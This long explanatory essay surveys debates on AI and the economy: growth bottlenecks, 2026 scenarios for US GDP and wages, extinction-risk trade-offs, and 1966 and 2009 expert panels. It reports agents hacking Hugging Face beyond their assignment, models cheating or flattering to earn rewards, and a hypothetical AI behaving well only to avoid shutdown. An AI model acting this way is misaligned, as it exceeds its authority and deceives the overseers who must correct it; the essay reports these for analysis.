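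Erdil takes explosive growth seriously, but in his debate with Kokotajlo he thought an intelligence explosion before 2029 unlikely. These views are consistent because such an intelligence explosion would come almost entirely from better software running on existing chips, whereas explosive economic growth can come from building more chips, power stations and robots.

### Bottlenecks

The usual objection is that a process can't go faster than its slowest necessary step. Verschuere and Cameron, who work for a trading firm, apply this to jobs. If a person must do a fifth of a job, AI can make the whole job at most five times as fast, even if it does the rest instantly. They estimate that AI can automate about 12% of the work in construction and 68% in information, technology and finance.

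Erdil and Besiroglu's third reason is that a bottleneck limits how far output can rise but doesn't necessarily keep growth slow on the way there. An economy that became five times as productive over ten years would grow by more than 17% a year. For growth to stay near 2%, people would have to keep doing much more than a fifth of each job, or firms would have to automate slowly.

The limit may also move. Verschuere and Cameron assume that it doesn't rise as AI improves, because physical work, regulation and personal relationships hold it down. Trammell and Korinek argue that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities. Once machines have all of these abilities, they can do any task a person can, including tasks nobody has invented yet. On this view, new kinds of work protect employment only until machines can do everything people can.

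Natural resources could also slow growth, but perhaps less than one might think. Under 5% of income goes to land and other natural resources. If machines replaced labour and natural resources kept a 5% share, technical progress of 1% a year would support economic growth of 20% a year, compared with about 1.5% now. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it.

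Research may have a bottleneck that is harder to remove. Ten million virtual chemists could propose drugs very quickly, but it would still take years of trials in patients to learn whether a drug prevents heart disease. Trammell and Korinek acknowledge that progress may depend on information people can get only by using things in the real world. The models can't show how much of this information simulations could replace.

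The bottleneck objection is strong only as long as some essential work still needs people or long waits. Most models that predict explosive growth assume machines can do everything, and much of the disagreement is about how close AI will get to that.

### The September 2026 scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, put low and high assumptions into the same model and calculated what each would mean for the US economy by 2030. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic published the paper through its own institute, and Acemoglu and other economists commented on an earlier version.

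The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers (managers, professionals, sales staff and office staff) make up 62% of employment, and AI can do some of their tasks. AI cannot do the tasks of the other group, which includes builders and electricians.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | Over 100% |
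| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Doubling time if that growth lasted | 29 years | 13 years | 4.5 years |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive workers' wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
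| Other workers' wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The first two rows correspond closely to Acemoglu's two numbers. In the modest scenario, AI can do 20% of tasks and people use it for a fifth of those, which gives 4%, close to his 4.6%. Multiplying the share of tasks by the gain on each, and allowing for labour's share of costs, gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% in the modest scenario and 14.4% in the extreme one. (The full model gives 13.4% for the extreme scenario.) The 14.4% is nearly 22 times Acemoglu's result, so economists could agree completely about the formula and still reach very different estimates because they chose different inputs. In the extreme scenario, the share of tasks is 6.5 times as large as his, and the saving per task is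 3.3 times as large.

In the extreme scenario, GDP rises more than productivity because firms also build 56% more capital. GDP rises by a third but the labour share falls by a quarter, so total wages are about what they would have been without AI, while capital income is 81% higher. Electricians and carers do well, but many accountants and programmers lose their jobs or take pay cuts.

The predicted raise for manual workers depends on robots not advancing quickly. Their work becomes scarce and expensive because machines can do almost everything else. If robots do advance quickly, much of that 34% could disappear. The economists in Karger's study expected something closer to this, with manual trades shrinking and white-collar work holding steady.

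Most of the 15.4% comes from AI spreading quickly through office work, not from the runaway loop. Faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity, because the model assumes that research still depends on physical work. Korinek and colleagues think this estimate is probably too low, since they left out some ways in which research and automation speed each other up. The spread through office work can happen only once, so without robots or faster research, growth would have to slow down again after 2030.

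The public expects something in between. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and put the median answers into the model. The result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8% higher and cognitive employment 4% lower by 2030. Answers varied widely, with about 30% of respondents thinking AI would save no time even on tasks that suited it and 49% thinking it would at least halve the time.

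It isn't yet possible to tell from employment figures which scenario is closest, because the scenarios differ little until after 2027. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek said the next year or two would show how rapidly AI was improving and spreading. A government that waits for that evidence will have little time to change how people receive an income, which would take much longer than setting up a few retraining schemes.

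### Whether firms would adopt AI slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that change will be slow, and their argument doesn't depend on AI being weak. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as a separate species that will act on its own and may become superintelligent.

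Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish improvements in AI methods from the products that use them, and from the changes people must make before those products are useful. Companies can improve the methods in months, but the other two steps take longer, especially where mistakes are dangerous. For example, hospitals bought a tool meant to give early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but it missed two thirds of cases in practice. After a few failures like that, doctors and regulators sensibly want more testing.

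Electric motors are the standard precedent. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with motors until they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor and reorganised the work, which took almost 40 years. If AI follows the same pattern, workers have decades to adjust and people have time to learn how to control the systems, which makes both job loss and extinction less worrying.

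Recent figures give it some support. Korinek and colleagues cite government surveys showing that 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025, and they estimate that even in mid-2026, people used AI for only about a tenth of the work it could do.

Unlike electricity, which couldn't help anyone redesign a factory, AI may speed up its own adoption by writing software, training staff and preparing the paperwork that regulators require, as AI Frontiers points out. New firms could also start with AI instead of waiting for old ones to reorganise. This is plausible, though more so for insurance companies than for hospitals, where adoption is slow because it takes time to see what happens to patients.

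A stronger reply is that the most dangerous uses of AI may not need wide adoption. An AI company can use its own systems for research without selling them to anyone. If that research quickly led to systems nobody could control, slow adoption by other firms would offer little protection. Slow diffusion is therefore a better reason to expect gradual job losses than to feel safe about loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer returns to the bottleneck argument, since they say that AI research also needs feedback from the real world.

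### Extinction as an economic cost

The scenarios by Korinek and colleagues leave out catastrophic risks, as most growth models do. A few growth economists now study these risks, including Jakub Growiec of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics. In slides for an AI safety seminar called *The economics of transformative AI*, he said his earlier attitude to growth was "the more, the better". He now also studies AI takeover and human extinction.

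Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who later co-wrote the September scenarios, asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. In his simplest example, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep the gains.

Another year of AI is worthwhile if the extra 10% of consumption outweighs a 1% chance of losing everything. This holds as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Evidence on how much people pay to avoid danger suggests a ratio of about six today, so society should start using AI. As people grow richer, each extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises. Society should stop using AI when the ratio reaches ten.

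How soon they stop depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. Economists describe this rate with a number called gamma but disagree about its size.

| Gamma | What each doubling of consumption adds to well-being | When society stops | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As much as the previous doubling | After 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
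| 2 | Half as much as the previous doubling | After 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | A quarter as much as the previous doubling | After 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

The society in the first row accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for becoming extremely rich. The other two stop within five years. All three rows assume the same growth and the same danger from AI, and differ only in how much the society values extra consumption, such as a second car or a tenth holiday.

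With a gamma of two, even unlimited wealth could raise a person's well-being by at most a sixth, because later purchases add almost nothing. That gain would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction, so someone who expects AI to make people a thousand times richer has a much weaker case for taking risks than it might seem.

Jones also considered AI that cures diseases. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra goods do, so people might accept a much higher risk for a longer life. The acceptable risk would then depend on whether AI's main benefit is medicine or more goods.

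The simple example assumes that everyone shares equally in the growth, but in the extreme September scenario GDP rises by 32% and total wages by only 0.5%. Suppose gamma is one, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, and the gains last for life. Someone whose consumption rose in line with GDP should then accept an extinction risk of up to about 4%, while someone whose consumption rose in line with total wages should accept no more than 0.08%. A worker with no shares therefore has far less reason than an investor to accept the risk from AI, even if neither loses a job. Both limits are below the 5% median in AI Impacts' survey.

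These are illustrations with very uncertain inputs, but they show that economists can analyse extinction with the same tools they use for growth.

### Superintelligence or "distorted intelligence"

Acemoglu has long thought that people worry about the wrong AI risks. In 2021 he advised readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence" and focus on the harms AI was already doing, including lost jobs and help for authoritarian governments. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* objected that present harms are no evidence against future ones, just as the worse hurricanes climate change already causes are no reason to stop worrying about a famine in 2100.

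By October 2026 Acemoglu was writing about AI systems that broke the rules. He asked on Twitter, "Is the problem superintelligence or distorted intelligence?" The economist Joshua Gans replied to this and six other questions, and *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects the questions and replies.

Acemoglu had explained the term in an article that Agenda Magasin published in Norwegian as *Vi har bygget en motor uten å sørge for at bilen kan*. His main example was OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents acknowledged in their logged reasoning that the hack went beyond their assignment, but they went ahead because they saw no other way to complete it.

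Acemoglu compared the AI to a car with a powerful engine and faulty steering and brakes, while many people saw a machine so capable that it was starting to take over. AI companies reward their models for results they can measure, such as completed tasks, test scores and satisfied users, and the models learn to get those results by cheating, hiding things or flattering people. Training for one skill also changes the whole model, so it may damage the model's behaviour elsewhere. Acemoglu suspects that such systems are fragile and become more likely to fail as people demand more of them. He sees no convincing sign that well-trained and well-supervised models would escape human control.

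Gans answered that the problem could be "super AND distorted intelligence", which is what AI safety researchers have traditionally feared. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips uses up everything on Earth, including people, to make more of them. It does harm because it is extremely good at pursuing a badly chosen goal.

Gans is right that Acemoglu's two descriptions can both be true. Acemoglu's account of how training goes wrong is close to what many alignment researchers say, but they disagree about what happens as AI improves. If distorted training makes systems too unreliable to be very powerful, they will cause accidents but not a takeover. This year's mathematical results count somewhat against this idea, because AI became extremely good at a task where success is easy to measure. The results are weaker evidence about running a company or a country,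 where success is hard to measure.

The Hugging Face incident also shows that AI does not have to be superintelligent to do things its developers never authorised. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that debates about AI safety should centre on whether AI will rapidly improve itself.

Acemoglu and Gans favor policies that might seem at odds with their forecasts. Acemoglu, who made the lowest growth estimate, wants to keep AI within safe areas and treat it more like a dangerous pathogen than an everyday tool. Gans thinks such restrictions would have prevented most current uses of AI and let only a privileged few experiment with it. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, and he is optimistic because people have learned to live with one another's distortions.

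People learned to live with one another by making mistakes and correcting them. That approach is reasonable for faulty tax software or a biased hiring tool, but people could not correct a mistake that killed everyone or left them unable to switch AI systems off.

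## Two expert panels that set a worry aside: automation in 1966 and superintelligence in 2009

People who doubt that AI could wipe out humanity often call the idea science fiction. In August 1965 the sociologist Daniel Bell used the same phrase about mass unemployment. In "The Bogey of Automation", an article for The New York Review of Books, he wrote that an economy where computers ran all the factories with a handful of workers remained "in the realm of science fiction". He thought such "specters" could only distract people from harder political and economic problems.

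Bell was then on a national commission that Congress had set up to study automation. In 2009 a panel of AI researchers came to a similar conclusion about superintelligence. Both panels still asked for work on problems they thought other people had exaggerated.

### The alarm about automation

When the Korean War ended in 1953, about 3% of American workers were unemployed. The rate settled at a higher level after each recession, and in the early 1960s it stayed at around 5.5%. Meanwhile, manufacturers were trying out machines such as the Milwaukee-Matic. *Automation Anxiety*, in The Wilson Quarterly, describes it as a machine tool that followed instructions on punched paper tape. In *Confronting Automation*, the historian Andrew Meade McGee writes of an "automation panic" in the press and among the public.

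On 9 March 1964 President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress to create a commission on automation (*Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, 1964). Thirteen days later 26 people calling themselves the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) wrote to Johnson that such measures seemed "bound to fall short". The group included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and Michael Harrington, who wrote about poverty.

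The Ad Hoc Committee's memorandum described three revolutions. Weapons could now destroy civilisation, people everywhere were demanding human rights, and "cybernation", the committee's word for computers combined with self-regulating machines, was changing how factories worked. The committee members called peace "the supreme issue" but wrote mostly about cybernation, because they thought Americans could not debate peace reasonably until they had dealt with joblessness and civil rights.

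The committee's argument about jobs started from the fact that most people need wages to buy things. If machines produced almost unlimited goods with less and less labour, the people they replaced could not afford those goods. Firms would then sell less and lay off more workers. It concluded that society should give everyone an adequate income as a right, whether or not they worked.

Some evidence supported the worry. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than in previous decades. The unemployment rate was about 15% for teenagers and about 30% for black teenagers. The committee estimated that over 8 million people wanted jobs and had none, twice the official count.

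### Why the commission blamed weak demand

The commission's 14 members included the heads of IBM, Polaroid and Texas Instruments, three union leaders and the civil rights leader Whitney Young, but only two economists. *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (The American Interest, 2020) describes two camps among experts at the time. Expansionists blamed unemployment on weak demand for goods and services, while structuralists blamed automation. Walter Reuther, the car workers' leader and a member of the commission, held a position between the two.

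In its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress mostly sided with the expansionists. It rejected the view that a "glut of productivity" was about to make paid work obsolete, and said this view "diverts attention from the real problems of our country and the world". People now make much the same objection to worries that AI could cause human extinction.

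The commission reasoned that if each worker produces 2.8% more every year and the labour force grows by 1.9%, the economy can produce about 4.7% more. Shorter working hours reduce that growth by 0.3 or 0.4 points. So people, firms and governments must buy about 4.3% more each year to keep unemployment from rising. In the late 1950s they bought too little, and unemployment rose. From 1960 to 1965 output grew by about 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1%.

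A large tax cut in 1964 provided something close to a test of whether machines had made unskilled people unemployable. If they had, the extra spending should have helped mainly skilled workers. But in 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among people with eight years of schooling or less, and only from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. The commission compared the labour market to a queue in which employers hire from the front. Education affects a person's place in the queue, and total demand determines how far down it employers go.

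This was good evidence against the structuralists, though the Vietnam War was also raising demand by then. Ben Seligman, who had signed the memorandum, argued in his Commentary article *Automation and the State* that output had grown by as much as 6% a year without creating jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. His claim is inconsistent with the 1965 figures, at least for the unskilled.

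The evidence that technology had not suddenly sped up was also fairly good. Output per hour had grown by 2% a year before 1947 and by 3.2% since, but much of the acceleration came from farming. Without farms, growth rose from 2% to 2.5%. One study for the commission found that, across 20 major inventions, the average time from discovery to commercial use had shrunk from 37 years in the early 20th century to 14 years after the Second World War. Fourteen years was still long enough for the commission to expect that it could already identify most inventions that would matter by 1975.

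A letter to The New York Review of Books objected that economists did not yet know how to measure technological change, and that Bell gave too much weight to productivity figures. The commission relied on the same figures and admitted that they also reflected education, health and equipment. Its forecast still held up, as American productivity growth slowed in the 1970s instead of taking off.

The commission's employment forecast is much weaker evidence. Government statisticians projected 88.7 million jobs for 1975, but they assumed 3% unemployment because the commission had told them to assume that policy would keep demand growing. The projection therefore cannot show whether mass unemployment was coming. Unemployment averaged 8.5% in 1975 because of a recession that followed a rise in oil prices, not because of automation.

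### The remedies it proposed anyway

Having rejected the memorandum's diagnosis, the commission recommended some of the same treatment.

| | Memorandum, 1964 | Commission, 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause of unemployment | Machines improve faster than many people can keep up | Demand grows too slowly |
| Income | An adequate income for everyone, as a right | A minimum income for poor families, after Congress studies how |
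| Public employment | At least $2 billion a year for public works | About $2 billion to start, for 500,000 jobs in public services |
| Pace of automation | Encourage it, but use licences to regulate its speed | Don't slow it down |

The commission proposed making the government the "employer of last resort", which would offer useful work in places like hospitals, schools and parks to people firms would not hire. It thought there was room for 5.3 million such jobs. It also asked Congress to study a negative income tax, in which families below a certain income receive money from the tax office instead of paying tax. This would cost between $2 billion and more than $20 billion a year, depending on the design.

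The commission gave a different reason for these measures than the memorandum had. It said that some people were too old, ill or badly educated to compete for jobs even in a boom, and that the country had become rich enough to support them. That reason doesn't depend on any forecast about machines, so someone can think automation will never cause mass unemployment and still favour a guaranteed income.

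### Evidence and interests in 1966

Several members of the commission had an interest in reassuring people about machines. Thomas Watson of IBM dissociated himself from recommendations about computers because his company sold them, but he still signed a report concluding that technology was not to blame for most unemployment. Two other businessmen, Philip Sporn and Patrick Haggerty, wanted quick help for displaced workers partly so that "resistance to change can be reduced". The commission also saw a public interest in "reducing resistance to progress", and Congress had asked it to recommend ways to promote technological change.

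But the union leaders had the opposite interest and also accepted the diagnosis. Reuther and two colleagues complained that the report lacked urgency, but they agreed that the problems of the next decade were economically solvable and that the obstacles were political. When people with opposed interests agree on a finding, the evidence is probably part of the reason. Their agreement is weaker support for the commission's dismissal of any slowdown in technology. The commission called a slowdown self-defeating in a few lines, with much less analysis than it gave to demand.

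The economist Wassily Leontief was less charitable in his review of the report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. He wrote that the government had appointed the commission "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment" and that its members had pursued agreement at any cost. He was interpreting the finished text, which includes members' signed objections but no minutes, drafts or votes, so readers can't tell from it whether the members followed the evidence to a reassuring answer or started with one. Bell published his conclusions six months before the report appeared, but he had attended six months of meetings by then.

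Leontief's objection to the economics was stronger. He imagined a 1907 commission on horses, which would have found that the number of working horses had risen for as long as anyone could remember, and that each horse was eating more oats for fewer hours of work. It might have forecast more jobs for horses on farms. Cars, trucks and tractors then replaced horses, and no amount of government spending could have prevented it. Leontief argued that once machines do a worker's job better and more cheaply, the important question is how to divide income between workers and the owners of capital.

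Leontief and the commission could both be right, because the commission looked only ten years ahead. In 1966 no machine could replace office workers the way tractors had replaced horses, and extra demand created jobs for people. The commission did not address whether extra demand would still do so if machines could do nearly everything.

### How a ten-year finding became a general rule

Others soon dropped the time limit. In a 2013 lecture, the economist Lawrence Summers recalled being a student in the early 1970s at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the commission's Robert Solow taught. He had learned there that "stupid people" thought automation would eliminate all jobs, while "smart people" knew that more production meant more income and so more demand. Summers said he was no longer so sure the smart people were right.

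Some people who dismissed the alarm still expected machines to become very capable. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, mocked "criers of alarm" about jobs in Dissent's *The Automation Bogy*. Yet in *The Shape of Automation*, the book he was defending there, he had predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. He was badly wrong about the date. He saw no contradiction in expecting both such machines and full employment, and the economists in Karger's study made a milder version of the same forecast.

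In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, estimated how many American jobs were at risk from automation. They and other experts judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. An algorithm learned from these judgments and from data on how much each occupation needs dexterity, creativity and social skill, then estimated the probability of automation for all 702 occupations in the study. They concluded that 47% of American jobs were in occupations at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two.

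Newspapers often reported this as a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne had estimated only what computers could technically do, not what firms would find worthwhile or how many new jobs would appear. In 2016 Melanie Arntz and colleagues looked at the tasks of individual workers instead of whole occupations and estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk. Two clerks with the same job title may do different tasks, and a computer may be able to replace only one of them.

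The 47% was a shaky estimate, but it gave governments and economists something specific to argue about. As the debate revived, the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014) returned to the 1966 report. Two years later, in *Jobs threatened by machines*, Porter (2016) reported in the New York Times that a "once 'stupid' concern" was gaining respect. He opened with Leontief's comparison of workers to horses. That was ten years before leading economists signed *We Must Act Now*. Machines had not caused mass unemployment in the meantime. The question became respectable because computers had improved and experts had changed their minds about what might come next.

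### The AAAI panel

The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, while the automation commission was meeting. For decades, few AI researchers discussed the idea publicly. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. The AAAI asked the panel to consider machines that might match or surpass human intelligence, and to address the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties.

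Horvitz led the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its members were leading AI researchers, including Thomas Dietterich, who later declined to take part in AI Impacts' survey. They talked by email and phone for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. In August, Horvitz and Selman published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

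The panel split into three groups:

- One examined the pace of AI progress and popular fears about it, including loss of control.
- Another looked at nearer problems, such as privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and criminals' use of AI.
- A third studied ethics and law, such as who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and what happens when machines act as if they had feelings.

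The 2009 panel was supposed to consider how AI would affect society, but it set aside the worry about superintelligence and did not mention unemployment in its interim report.

Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The group suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted more attention paid to shorter-term problems. But the panel thought it would be valuable to do more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, which is close to what alignment researchers now do. Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and study how likely it was.

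If the panel didn't yet have a clear definition of an intelligence explosion, it was too early to tell the public that one was unlikely. The panel knew of no case in which anyone had used AI for sophisticated malware, but it still recommended work on defences before any evidence of such attacks appeared. It could have recommended the same early work on loss of control and left out the reassurance.

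### What the panel had to go on

The 1966 commission published 1,787 pages of background studies, by Leontief's count. The AAAI panel's interim report is a few pages long and has no forecasts, probabilities or detailed arguments against an intelligence explosion. Its closest thing to evidence is that AI had progressed gradually, at a pace researchers found "somewhat disappointing". In 2009 that was a fair reason to doubt that superintelligence was close, but it had little bearing on whether people could control such a system if someone built one.

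Horvitz and Selman were open about wanting to calm people. They wrote that a book and a forthcoming film about the "singularity", a point at which machines transform civilisation beyond recognition, had created a sense of urgency among non-experts. The panel also wanted to teach outsiders about AI's promise. AI research depends on public money and goodwill, so researchers have an obvious reason to reassure the public and promote the field.

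But researchers who thought the risk was tiny would also have wanted to calm people, so the wish to reassure doesn't show that the panel's judgment was biased. The interim report doesn't record how many members disagreed with the "overall" view, or who they were. The panel's members all worked in or close to AI, so it lacked a check that the automation commission had in 1966, when union leaders had every reason to object if the businessmen played down the threat to jobs.

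Several years later, in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings "came from outside AI" and struck the panel as too alarmist. This suggests that outsiders started at a disadvantage, though it doesn't prove the panel ignored the warnings because of who gave them. When a scholarly book reprinted the report by Horvitz and Selman (2012), three years after it first appeared, the report was still only an interim one.

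### How superintelligence became respectable

Selman wrote that, about five years after the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. His main explanation was that machine perception had started to work, with computers learning to recognise what was in a picture after decades of disappointment. The panel's main evidence had been slow progress, so it was reasonable for researchers to reconsider when progress sped up.

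The arguments also became easier to find. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) made the case for instrumental convergence and argued that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. Its most troubling point was that such a system might behave well while it was weak because it would expect people to shut it down otherwise. Good behaviour in tests would then be poor evidence of safety. The book didn't show that superintelligence was near, but it did counter the assumption that engineers would notice any problem and fix it.

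In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Horvitz, Selman and Dietterich all signed it. The letter was much milder than Bostrom's book and didn't mention extinction, which made it easy to sign. An attached list of research topics included the control of very capable systems and AI's effects on jobs. It also quoted the 2009 panel, including its call for more research on how to verify complex systems. The panel's report was meant to reassure people, but it also helped justify the research that worried people wanted. The one-sentence statement on extinction came eight years later.

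In the same year, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known dismissal of worries about superintelligence. He said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He also called talk of killer robots a distraction from the serious subject of what machines would do to workers, whereas Bell had called mass unemployment the distraction in 1965.

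Ng has a reasonable point about priorities, since work on a distant problem may be wasted if nobody knows what form the problem will take. But overpopulation on Mars would develop slowly and visibly, so the settlers could deal with it as it grew. If Bostrom is right, a superintelligent system might give no such warning, and people might not get a second chance. Stuart Russell replied to Ng that if humanity were already spending heavily on moving everyone to Mars, somebody should ask what they would breathe when they arrived.

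The AAAI has since made human-level AI an ordinary topic. In March 2025 it published a report on the future of AI research, led by its president, Francesca Rossi. The report covers 17 topics, and its first public discussion dealt with artificial general intelligence, as AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) describes. A Brookings article cites the report's finding that 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. The survey came before this year's advances in mathematics. It also covered only one route to general intelligence, so someone could have answered "unlikely" and still expected another method to work within a few years.

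## Experiments on how the public responds to warnings about extinction and about jobs

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed it. The statement didn't explain how AI could cause extinction or what governments should do, so people who disagreed about both could sign it.

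Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The researchers then asked a new sample for their reasons. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, 23.4% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said AI was not a threat yet. Only 2.9% mentioned science fiction. The statement's reference to nuclear war may have prompted the most common objection, since many people replied that AI was nowhere near as bad.

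Other critics thought the statement did harm. In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, which argues against that editorial, also quotes a Washington Post article that traced the worry to thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture". Emily Bender and Alex Hanna complained in Scientific American that too much research on AI comes from company labs or from academics with industry funding. The claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes is called the *distraction hypothesis*. For about a year people argued over it with very little evidence on either side.

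### Whether headlines about extinction distract people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they couldn't quietly change them to suit the results.

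Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that the writing quality would be similar across groups.

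Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job losses. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing.

| What people rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
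|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so they adjusted for the likelihood that some results would be striking by luck. After that, only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 were statistically significant. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, and there was no consistent sign that the headlines reduced worry about anything else.

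Only the −0.42 result looks like distraction. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance. The effect disappeared in the June experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one chosen at random, so the May result was probably chance. Even so, the article's title is a little stronger than its data justify. Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

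Participants in every group thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause immediate harms than catastrophes, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Someone who took extinction literally would presumably rate its impact far above that of biased software, so many participants may not have been picturing the end of humanity.

### What the experiments leave open

The five headlines raised worry about catastrophe by only 0.28 points, about 7% of the distance from one end of the five-point scale to the other. Such a small increase was unlikely to reduce people's other worries, but months of alarming news might have a larger effect.

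Ratings are also a poor measure of attention, because a participant can give every harm the top score. Senate committees, newspaper editors and foundations have limited time, space and money, so they have to choose which harms to focus on. Critics such as the editors of Nature were worried mostly about people like these, whom Hoes and Gilardi didn't study. Participants in the first two experiments also ranked the outcomes, which forces a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi's argument that extinction warnings don't distract from immediate harms relies on the ratings.

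Evidence about funders is sparse. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Ford's previous grant to the group, in 2021, was $0.57 million over five years. The annual amount almost quadrupled at the height of the talk about extinction. One grant can't show what Ford would have given otherwise, but the increase isn't what the distraction hypothesis would predict.

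Arvind Narayanan, who calls AI a "normal technology", used to believe that warnings about extinction distract from AI's present harms, and now says he was wrong. He distinguishes between distracting individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, and distracting the coalitions that influence policy. He thinks neither has happened, and that campaigners on safety and on present harms have often benefited from each other's work. Legislators can even take a warning about extinction to be about jobs, as Senator Blumenthal did with Altman's warning about humanity's existence.

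### Seismic's test of 18 messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 short messages about AI in an online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The team wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI risk.

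The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each person saw 15 different sets of four messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. On average, each person saw each message about three times, and the whole sample saw it about 3,500 times.

A message's score depends on how often people pick it as the best and how often as the worst. If a message appears 100 times and people pick it as the best 40 times and as the worst 10 times, it scores well. If they pick it as the best and the worst equally often, it scores about zero. This method prevents people from calling everything important, which they can do when giving marks out of ten. The ratings in the Zurich experiments had that weakness.

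Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did well, followed by messages about weapons of mass destruction. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last.

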